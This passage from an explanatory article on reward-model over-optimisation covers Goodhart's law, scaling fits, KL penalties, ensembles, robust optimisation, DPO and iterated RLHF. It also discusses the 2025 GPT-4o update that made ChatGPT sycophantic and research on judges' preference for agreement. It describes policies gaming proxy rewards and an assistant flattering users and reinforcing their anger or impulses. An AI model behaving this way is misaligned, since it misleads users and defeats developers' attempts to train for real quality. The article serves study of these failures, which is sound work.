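Larger proxies gave better results. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the coefficients for best-of-n changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same $\alpha$ for every proxy, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. One can therefore predict the peak for a reward model of a new size from the results for other sizes, at least within the same family of models.

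More comparisons also helped, but less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues checked whether the proxies had simply had too little training by repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. The loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different comparisons. Repeating comparisons therefore helped far less than adding new ones. Larger proxies did not need noticeably less data to get past the threshold. This last result contradicted others inside OpenAI, so Gao and colleagues warn that it may be a quirk of their setup.

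Policy size made less difference than Gao and colleagues had expected. A more capable policy might find a reward model's flaws sooner, which would make true reward peak earlier. But although a policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also similar. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, however, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

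### Why noise alone does not explain the fall

Suppose the proxy's only fault is regressional, meaning independent noise added to the true reward. Let both follow bell curves centred on zero, with variance 1 for the true reward and 0.5 for the noise. The proxy reward then has variance 1.5. Among answers with a given proxy reward $\hat r$, the average true reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid\hat r]=\hat r\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(r)}{\operatorname{Var}(r)+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}=\hat r\cdot\frac{1}{1.5}$$

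A proxy gain of 3 therefore predicts a true gain of 2, and the remaining 1 is luck. A proxy gain of 6 predicts a true gain of 4, so the gap between the two doubles, but the true gain does too.

The fraction in the formula is positive as long as true reward varies, however noisy the proxy is. Answers with higher scores are therefore better on average, so picking the highest-scoring answer is still the best policy. The true gain will be smaller than the developer hoped, but more optimisation will not reduce it.

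The effect of the noise depends largely on whether it has thin tails, as a bell curve does. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that with heavy-tailed noise, where huge errors are rare but not negligible, true reward can fall as the proxy rises. Gao and colleagues recognise that unusual noise could explain their falling curves, but they think extremal Goodhart is the main cause.

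Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe two ways for extremal Goodhart to happen. One is that the proxy is a simplification that works only in the range where people collected the data. Suppose an answer's true reward depends only on its length $L$, in hundreds of tokens, and equals $2L-L^2/4$. The best length is then 400 tokens. If the training data contain only answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens, a reward model could fit them with the straight line $0.83+L$:

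| Length, in tokens | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| 200 | 3.00 | 2.83 |
| 300 | 3.75 | 3.83 |
| 400 | 4.00 | 4.83 |
| 600 | 3.00 | 6.83 |
| 800 | 0.00 | 8.83 |

The example contains no noise, and on the training data this reward model ranks every pair correctly and is never wrong by more than 0.17. But optimisation favours the longest answer, and beyond 400 tokens, longer answers raise the learned reward while lowering the true reward. The developer would not discover this by collecting more comparisons of short answers unless the reward model was flexible enough to learn the curve.

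The other possibility, extremal Goodhart, is that the proxy is accurate within the observed range but its relationship to the goal changes outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that gives readings that are too low in winds faster than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. On this account, extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

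Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between the initial slopes of proxy and gold reward to regressional Goodhart, and most of $\beta$ to extremal Goodhart. The fall in $\beta$ for larger proxies would then mean that larger reward models lose less accuracy on unfamiliar answers. By the same reasoning, collecting fresh comparisons during training should reduce the loss from $\beta$ but not the regressional shortfall. This interpretation is plausible, but the experiments did not isolate the two effects, and their causes can't be identified from the fitted coefficients alone.

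### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one, derived from their upper bound on the gain in true reward. The bound grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$ for $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats.

The proof treats the two limits separately. Start with the KL budget. An answer drawn from the reference policy has a true reward that follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A standard inequality limits how much the average of any quantity $f$ can rise when a policy moves $K$ nats from the reference:

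$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]\;\le\;K+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{f}\big]$$

Now take $f=t(r-\mu)$, where $t$ is any positive number. For a bell curve the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This explains why gold reward at first rises roughly in proportion to $d$, the square root of the KL divergence.

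The data limit comes from the number of compared answers relevant to a prompt, which is at most about $2pM$ if a share $p$ of all answers is relevant. Bounding the expected maximum of that many draws gives the same expression as before, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a policy that gets near the upper limit. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, or about 775 for 300,000 comparisons, and compare every pair to get their full ranking. Given a prompt, the policy picks a random group of about $e^K$ relevant answers and gives the highest-ranked one. When both budgets are large, its gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the limit. Noisy labels require more comparisons but don't change the rate of growth, because ranking answers by the share of comparisons they win averages out the noise.

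Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the leading term, $\sqrt{\log M}$, by a factor of $\sqrt{12.6/6.4}$, or about 40%. To raise it another 41%, the developer would have to square the number of comparisons, from 300,000 to 90 billion. The data limit can rise by a larger percentage when few answers are relevant to each prompt, because it starts lower. With $p=0.01$, it rises by 84% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

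### Testing the effect of data

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with newer and larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from LMArena's public data and had a 4-billion-parameter assistant write 600 answers to each. The gold model then labelled 300 pairs of answers per prompt, and the researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons.

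To test the proxies, the researchers used 128 new prompts, each with 8,192 answers. For each proxy, they tried best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws, a distance of about 8 nats from the original model, and recorded the highest average gold reward. They also applied the reweighting formula for penalised training directly to the 8,192 answers, a method they call tilting. In some runs, they added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

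The table shows how well four curves fit the results from tilting. Each figure is an $R^2$, the share of the variation in peak gold reward that the curve accounts for.

| Proxy and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
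| 4 billion, exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Best-of-n gave very similar figures, and with exact labels the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy reached 0.989 under both methods. The results rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root, and returns from extra comparisons diminish very quickly.

The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over plain $\log M$ is much weaker. For the smallest proxy the two fit about equally well, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fit slightly better. With exact labels, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for both larger proxies. But the curves have almost the same shape in this range. When scaled to meet at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. The choice would matter for extrapolation, because another thousandfold increase in data would add 85% of the earlier rise under $\sqrt{\log M}$ and 111% under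 $\log M$.

The fits also do not test the 40% figure, because Aouad and colleagues fitted $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$ with both $a$ and $b$ free. A good fit therefore supports the shape of the curve but not the size of the increase.

The close fit is also harder to interpret because the experiment differs from the theorem. In the theorem, the policy has no information about an answer that appears in no comparison, but the experiment's test prompts were all new, so the proxies could only succeed by generalising from other prompts. The share $p$ is meant to represent this kind of generalisation, but Aouad and colleagues don't estimate it. They recommend a KL budget of about $\log(pM)$, which a developer can't calculate without $p$. For 300,000 comparisons, the theorem's two limits meet at a KL budget of about 13 nats if $p=1$ and 6.4 if $p=0.001$.

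Aouad and colleagues also increased $M$ by adding prompts, from two in the smallest data set to 1,000 in the largest, always with 300 comparisons each. The improvement may therefore reflect the variety of prompts more than the number of comparisons, and a developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less. The theorem's bell curves are also an approximation. For the four prompts whose gold scores they plotted, all the distributions had a longer tail on the low side.

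### What a gold model leaves out

Tilting, like best-of-n, only selects among answers that the reference policy has already written. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training to future work, so their formula for data has not been tested on the harder case of answers that would not turn up in 8,192 draws. Gao and colleagues did train policies with PPO, but their models were much smaller, and their gold model and proxies all started as versions of GPT-3. They warn that such similarities between reward models may make the results a poor guide to training on human judgements. The 2026 study used a gold model and proxies from different families, so this is less of a concern there.

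Neither study can detect the mistakes people make when judging answers, because the gold model's score is correct by definition. In the riddle about holes and water, the gold model scored the pothole answer at 0.55 and "A sponge" at 0.48. Most people would say the sponge is right, but the experiment counts the change from sponge to pothole as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge such mistakes as a second source of over-optimisation that their setup doesn't capture.

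The omission probably makes the curves too optimistic for real training. The 2022 gold model learned from choices made by InstructGPT's contractors. If they tended to overrate confident answers, the gold model may have learned to do the same. A policy could then earn more gold reward by becoming more confident without becoming more accurate, even as its answers got worse for users.

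## Attempts to prevent over-optimisation

Developers see only the proxy reward during training, so they cannot tell when true reward has peaked and training should stop. They have instead tried to keep the policy close to its starting point, make the reward harder to exploit, train without a separate reward model, and collect new comparisons as the policy changes.

### KL penalties

The standard training objective includes a safeguard, the KL penalty, with weight $1/s$. Gao and colleagues varied this weight using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A heavier penalty made the policy settle closer to the reference policy, but the gold reward at any given distance was about the same with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping. It did raise the proxy reward at a given distance, so judging by the proxy alone would have overestimated the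 benefit. Gao and colleagues had some evidence that this result was particularly sensitive to training settings, so the penalty may help more in other set-ups.

Early stopping is still useful, but a penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimisation can reduce performance. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with open models and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between judges. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty weight of 0.2 ($s=5$) to eliminate over-optimisation, and this significantly lowered the final gold reward.

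*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty gives no protection when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. For example, suppose errors are independent of quality, and a share $x^{-3}$ of the reference policy's answers have an error of $x$ or more. Suppose a second policy gives such answers a share $10/x$ of the time and otherwise copies the reference policy. Its average proxy reward is higher by at least 10, whatever $x$ is, but its true reward is the same. The table shows how far this policy is from the reference, and how far it would be if errors had a thin tail, with a share of $e^{-x}$ instead of $x^{-3}$.

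| Size of error, x | Share of answers with that error | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, thin tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can get the same extra reward at almost zero KL divergence from the reference policy by making its errors rarer and more extreme. At $x=1{,}000$, its divergence is already below the 0.19 nats of best-of-2 sampling. With a thin tail, the divergence never falls much below 10 nats.

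The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it does not show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training under a fixed KL limit would probably leave true reward no higher than the original model's, because lowering quality elsewhere lets the policy make more extreme errors. Capping the reward would prevent this but can cause other errors. For example, a share-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

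Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens roughly followed a bell curve, as did the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Since sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score very highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's texts, but the Llama model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the Llama model and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. These reward models therefore seem safe from the failure that heavy tails can cause, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

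But Gao and colleagues did see true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are thin-tailed and independent of quality, and true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise true reward indefinitely. They think true reward most likely fell because errors depend on quality, though they say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

They illustrate this dependence with a true reward that follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 for answers within 1 point of the average. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. But a score of 6 is far more likely to come from a near-average answer with a large error than from an exceptional answer, so selecting for higher scores never raises average true reward above 1. If the errors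 were concentrated on bad answers instead, true reward would fall, as it did in the three-answer example at the start.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answers. If one model overrates an answer and the others don't, their disagreement is a warning. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They then combined the scores by taking the average, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

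$$\hat r_{\text{combined}}=\bar r-\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\hat r_i-\bar r)^2$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average of the $k$ scores, and the sum divided by $k$ is their variance. With $\lambda=0.5$, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-n sampling, three invented answers would score as follows:

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
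|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Overrated by one model | 0.0, 0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 6.0 | 1.24 | −0.10 | −1.60 |
| Overrated by all five | 3.0, 3.2, 2.9, 3.1, 2.8 | 3.00 | 2.80 | 2.99 |

Both pessimistic rules reject the answer that one model badly overrates, while averaging the five models' scores does not. Neither rule can detect an error that all five models share.

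Coste and colleagues saw no over-optimisation under either pessimistic rule in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws. With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over single reward models when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. Plain averaging still led to over-optimisation with the noisy labels. Under PPO, pessimistic scoring reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, one-twentieth of the weight required with a single reward model, and it did not notably reduce gold reward.

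These labels were kinder to ensembles than human judgements would be. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, whereas people often make the same mistakes as one another. Write each model's score as

$$\hat r_i=r+c+e_i$$

where $c$ is the error that all the models share and $e_i$ is model $i$'s own error. Averaging more models shrinks the contribution of $e_i$, and pessimistic scoring penalises answers where the $e_i$ differ, but both leave $c$ unchanged.

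Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data to study the errors that reward models share. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed within each size. They then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. These had almost the same accuracy on comparisons similar to their training data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run were more likely to overrate the same answers.

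The reward models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles all started from the same pretrained model, so they probably shared many errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles built from separate pretraining runs did better, although pretraining is expensive. Both kinds of ensemble outperformed single reward models.

Pretraining the members of a reward model ensemble separately did not remove errors that came from the preference data. Every member had learned similar preferences, and optimisation amplified them. Summaries became too short when training rewarded factual consistency and too long when it rewarded overall quality. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

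Taking the lowest score also requires scores from different reward models to be comparable, and by default they may not be. A reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, so two models can rank answers identically while one gives lower scores throughout. The lowest score would then always come from that model. Eisenstein and colleagues made the scores comparable by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the rewards of the two answers in each pair towards a sum of zero. They still found that taking the lowest score worked less well than other ways of combining scores.

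Later ensemble methods need less computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several, including reward models that share one network but have separate scoring layers, and methods that average the parameters of several reward models into one. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that ensembles offer less protection the more their members have in common.

### Robust optimisation

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) extend pessimism from a few reward models to every reward function that has a given correlation $\rho$ with the proxy on the reference policy's answers. They assume that the true reward is one of these functions and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them.

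Rescale the proxy reward so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1 over the reference policy's answers, and do the same for the unknown true reward. The true reward must then have the form

$$R=\rho\hat R+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;W$$

where $W$ also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. The correlation says nothing else about $W$. In the worst case, $W$ is low exactly where the policy has raised an answer's probability by more than the proxy reward accounts for. The guaranteed gain is then

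$$\rho G-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-G^2}$$

Here $G$ is the trained policy's average rescaled proxy reward. The distance $\chi^2$ is the squared proportional change in an answer's probability, averaged over answers drawn from the reference policy.

In the earlier three-answer example, the learned and true rewards have a correlation of 0.93 over the reference policy's answers. In that table's units, the formula gives a gain of 0.46 at $s=1$ and a loss of 1.37 at $s=2$. Both match the actual change in true reward, so this objective would correctly reject the $s=2$ policy. The match is exact only because, with three answers, $W$ has just two possible forms. For a real assistant, the worst case will usually be much worse than the actual change.

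The choice of distance also matters, because $\chi^2$ distance grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy makes very rare answers common. In the heavy-tailed example above, the $\chi^2$ distance is about $100x$. At $x=10{,}000$ it is about one million, although the policy's KL divergence from the reference is only 0.02 nats.

The guarantee depends on knowing $\rho$, which developers cannot calculate without the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, but acknowledge there is no principled way to choose it. The guarantee also covers only policies whose answers the reference policy could have given. The method trains another network to estimate how much more probable each answer has become, and that network may be unreliable for rare answers.

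### DPO without a separate reward model

DPO removes the step of training a reward model, but it doesn't remove the learned reward. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the reweighting formula, $\pi_s=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{s\hat r}/Z$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$\hat r(x,y)=\frac{1}{s}\log\frac{\pi_s(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\frac{1}{s}\log Z(x)$$

The total $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. Putting the rest into the usual reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

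$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{s}\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{1}{s}\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training can now adjust the policy directly to fit the comparisons. Suppose that $s=10$ and that training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The implicit rewards then differ by only 0.14, which gives a predicted preference of 53%. For a prediction of 90%, the ratio between the two probabilities would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. If the preferred answer is 200 tokens long, raising the probability of each of its tokens by about 12% is enough.

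DPO pushes hardest on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO leads to over-optimisation even though it has no separate reward model to query, with the same rise and fall in gold reward as in ordinary RLHF. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven penalty weights, and tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. As a stand-in for gold reward, they used the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-written ones in the data set.

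For all three methods, loosening the penalty first raised the win rate and then lowered it. With loose penalties, most runs of the largest model did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model started to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation when trained with IPO. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve, $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, which they used for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The results therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but don't show which of these two formulas is better. A win rate also cannot exceed 100%, unlike a reward, and GPT-4's preferences may differ from people's.

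This is partly because comparisons don't fully determine the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers that are equally likely under the reference policy. The data compare the first two answers twice, and each wins once. The DPO loss is then lowest when those two answers have equal probability. A policy that gives each of them half the time achieves this, but so does one that nearly always gives the third answer, which no judge has seen, and splits the remaining probability equally between the first two. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues confirmed in a small simulated task that DPO, IPO and SLiC can all shift substantial probability to answers outside the data.

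Knowing when to stop training is also difficult. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons had little or no correlation with the win rate. The training loss didn't strongly predict the win rate either, so developers need to test the policy's answers separately.

### Repeated rounds of feedback

Developers can also collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes. In repeated RLHF, they train the policy, ask judges to compare its new answers, fit a new reward model and train again. The reward model is then trained on the kind of answers the policy now gives.

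Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to predict the benefit. They assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, and that the distances $d$ covered in successive rounds add up. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$, the total gain in gold reward is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k$$

The last term is the benefit of repetition. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, as in the previous section, a single round reaches its peak gain of 1.36 at 7.4 nats. At the same total distance, two rounds would gain 2.30, four 3.24 and eight 4.19. Each doubling adds about 0.94, so each additional round adds less than the one before.

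The prediction cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds, because the gain would grow without limit. Each new round starts at the steep beginning of the curve, where the formula is least reliable. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down below some minimum distance per round, but did not know what that distance was.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. In the most successful version, they trained each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarted the policy from the supervised model. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, the gold reward of first-round policies fell below zero, while that of fourth-round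 policies stayed positive. For most versions, gains shrank after three rounds, and slight over-optimisation remained after four.

Part of the improvement came from having more data, since the fourth reward model could learn from four times as many comparisons as the first. But policies also improved when each reward model learned only from the latest 1,000 prompts, so fresh answers helped even without a larger data set.

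The experiment doesn't directly test Gao and colleagues' formula, which assumes that each round continues from the previous policy and covers only a short distance. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy, each round was long enough for over-optimisation to set in, and later rounds couldn't reverse it. In the third and fourth rounds, the average gold reward never rose above zero. Restarting was safer, but it discarded any useful progress the policy had made. Averaging the latest policy's parameters with those of its starting point gave steady improvement but didn't recover the runs that had over-optimised most severely.

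### Comparing the remedies

Wolf and colleagues' study is also one of the more useful comparisons of these remedies because it tests several with the same models and data, always with a weak KL penalty. With 70-million-parameter reward models, training on all the preference comparisons collected so far worked best, and averaging the scores of the reward models from every round was no better than using the latest one alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging and taking the lowest score both worked considerably better, and by the fourth round they came close to training on all the comparisons.

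Wolf and colleagues' weaker results for ensembles don't contradict those of Coste and colleagues, who trained all five of their reward models on the same comparisons. Wolf and colleagues combined models from different rounds. Some of those models had not been trained on answers like the current policy's, so they may have added little.

The 2026 robust-optimisation experiments covered five tasks. One was RLHF, with a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. In that task, an ensemble improved true reward only slightly over the reference policy, and its worst-case reward was lower than the robust method's. The robust method's advantage in worst-case reward is weak evidence on its own, because that is what the method maximises. Its average true reward across the tasks was merely competitive with that of the alternatives. Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest combining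 the two approaches by using a better reward model or an ensemble as the proxy and the worst-case objective to limit how far the policy can exploit it.

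## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

Most of the experiments in the last two sections used small models and simulated judges. In April 2025, what looks like the same kind of failure appeared in ChatGPT, which by OpenAI's count had 500 million weekly users. An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it endorsed or praised what users said at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

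OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation) to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

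### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI published two accounts of the update. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had been trying to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

The second account, from 2 May, is more specific. OpenAI prepares an update by testing many small changes to the training process separately and then combining them. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer, for instance on whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. This update combined changes involving user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made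 things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

It is unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. OpenAI had collected them for years, so Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, was surprised that this seemed to be the first time they had influenced the model in this way. But in its first account, OpenAI mentions such ratings as a normal part of training its models.

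OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", and neither account reports a controlled test. One such test would retrain the model with every change except the thumbs-based reward, then compare how often the two versions flatter users. OpenAI also didn't publish the weights of the reward signals or say what the primary signal was. Its staff could see far more than outsiders can, so the explanation deserves some credence, but nobody outside the company can check it.

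The explanation is at least plausible, because combining rewards can reverse a preference quite suddenly. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs-based reward scores the flattering answer 2 points above the frank one. Training uses a weighted average of the two, with $s=5$:

| Weight on primary reward | Weight on thumbs-based reward | Frank answer's lead | Effect on the odds between the two answers |
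|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 148 times better for the frank answer |
| 80% | 20% | 0.4 | 7.4 times better for the frank answer |
| 60% | 40% | −0.2 | 2.7 times better for the flattering answer |

Suppose two separate changes to training each move 20 points of weight away from the primary reward. The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one only if both changes are made, so a developer who tested them one at a time would not have foreseen this. The numbers are invented, but the example is consistent with OpenAI's remark that each change had looked beneficial individually.

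### Why testing did not stop the launch

Before a launch, OpenAI runs the new model on fixed sets of test prompts, has experienced staff talk to it, and tries it on a small share of users. For this update, the fixed tests generally looked good, including those that measured behaviour, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the staff said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

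OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o and were researching related issues such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI therefore had to weigh the update's good metrics against a few people's vague sense that something was wrong. It launched the update and later said this was the wrong decision.

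The A/B test, a trial with users, was a weak check for flattery because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users tend to like flattery, it raises both the reward in training and the score in the trial. InstructGPT's win rates had the same weakness.

Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting these measurements over its testers. That is easier to say in hindsight, because OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. Without that figure, it is hard to know how much weight their unease deserved at the time.

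In the second account, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those with hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

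In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to change training, give users more choice over the assistant's personality, and weight feedback heavily toward long-term satisfaction. But users still judge their own long-term satisfaction, so this weighting would correct the bias only if people who enjoy flattery in the moment come to dislike it later.

### Whether judges prefer agreement

There was already evidence that human feedback favours agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of answers from preference data that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own views. They then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes the chance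 that the human judge prefers an answer when the other features are equal.

The regression predicted 71.3% of the judges' choices on pairs it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

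No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can turn a slight preference into a strong one, as in the earlier example of brief and detailed answers. At $s=10$, a 56% preference multiplies the odds by 11.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people and reward models can distinguish convincing falsehoods from the truth. They wrote prompts based on 266 common misconceptions. For each, they produced an answer that agreed with the user, a bare correction, and a correction that explained the mistake. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

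The 95% figure exaggerates the preference for agreement. Sharma and colleagues picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts, using another reward model to find the most appealing one, while the bare corrections gave no details. Some of the gap probably comes from this difference in explanation. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, although the agreeing answers were still the only ones selected this way.

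Five crowd workers without internet access judged each pair of answers, one agreeing with a misconception and the other correcting it with an explanation. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers had not written the prompts and were not defending their own beliefs, so their mistakes are better evidence that persuasive answers can fool people than that people enjoy agreement.

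The researchers found mixed effects on sycophancy when they optimised against the Claude 2 reward model. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat a user's mistake, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet, and its tendency to praise a text more when the user claimed to like it also grew. But when they used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model, the chosen responses were less likely to repeat users' mistakes or adopt their wrong answers. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began. A reward model that sometimes favours agreement therefore doesn't always produce a more sycophantic assistant.

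### When optimisation increases agreement

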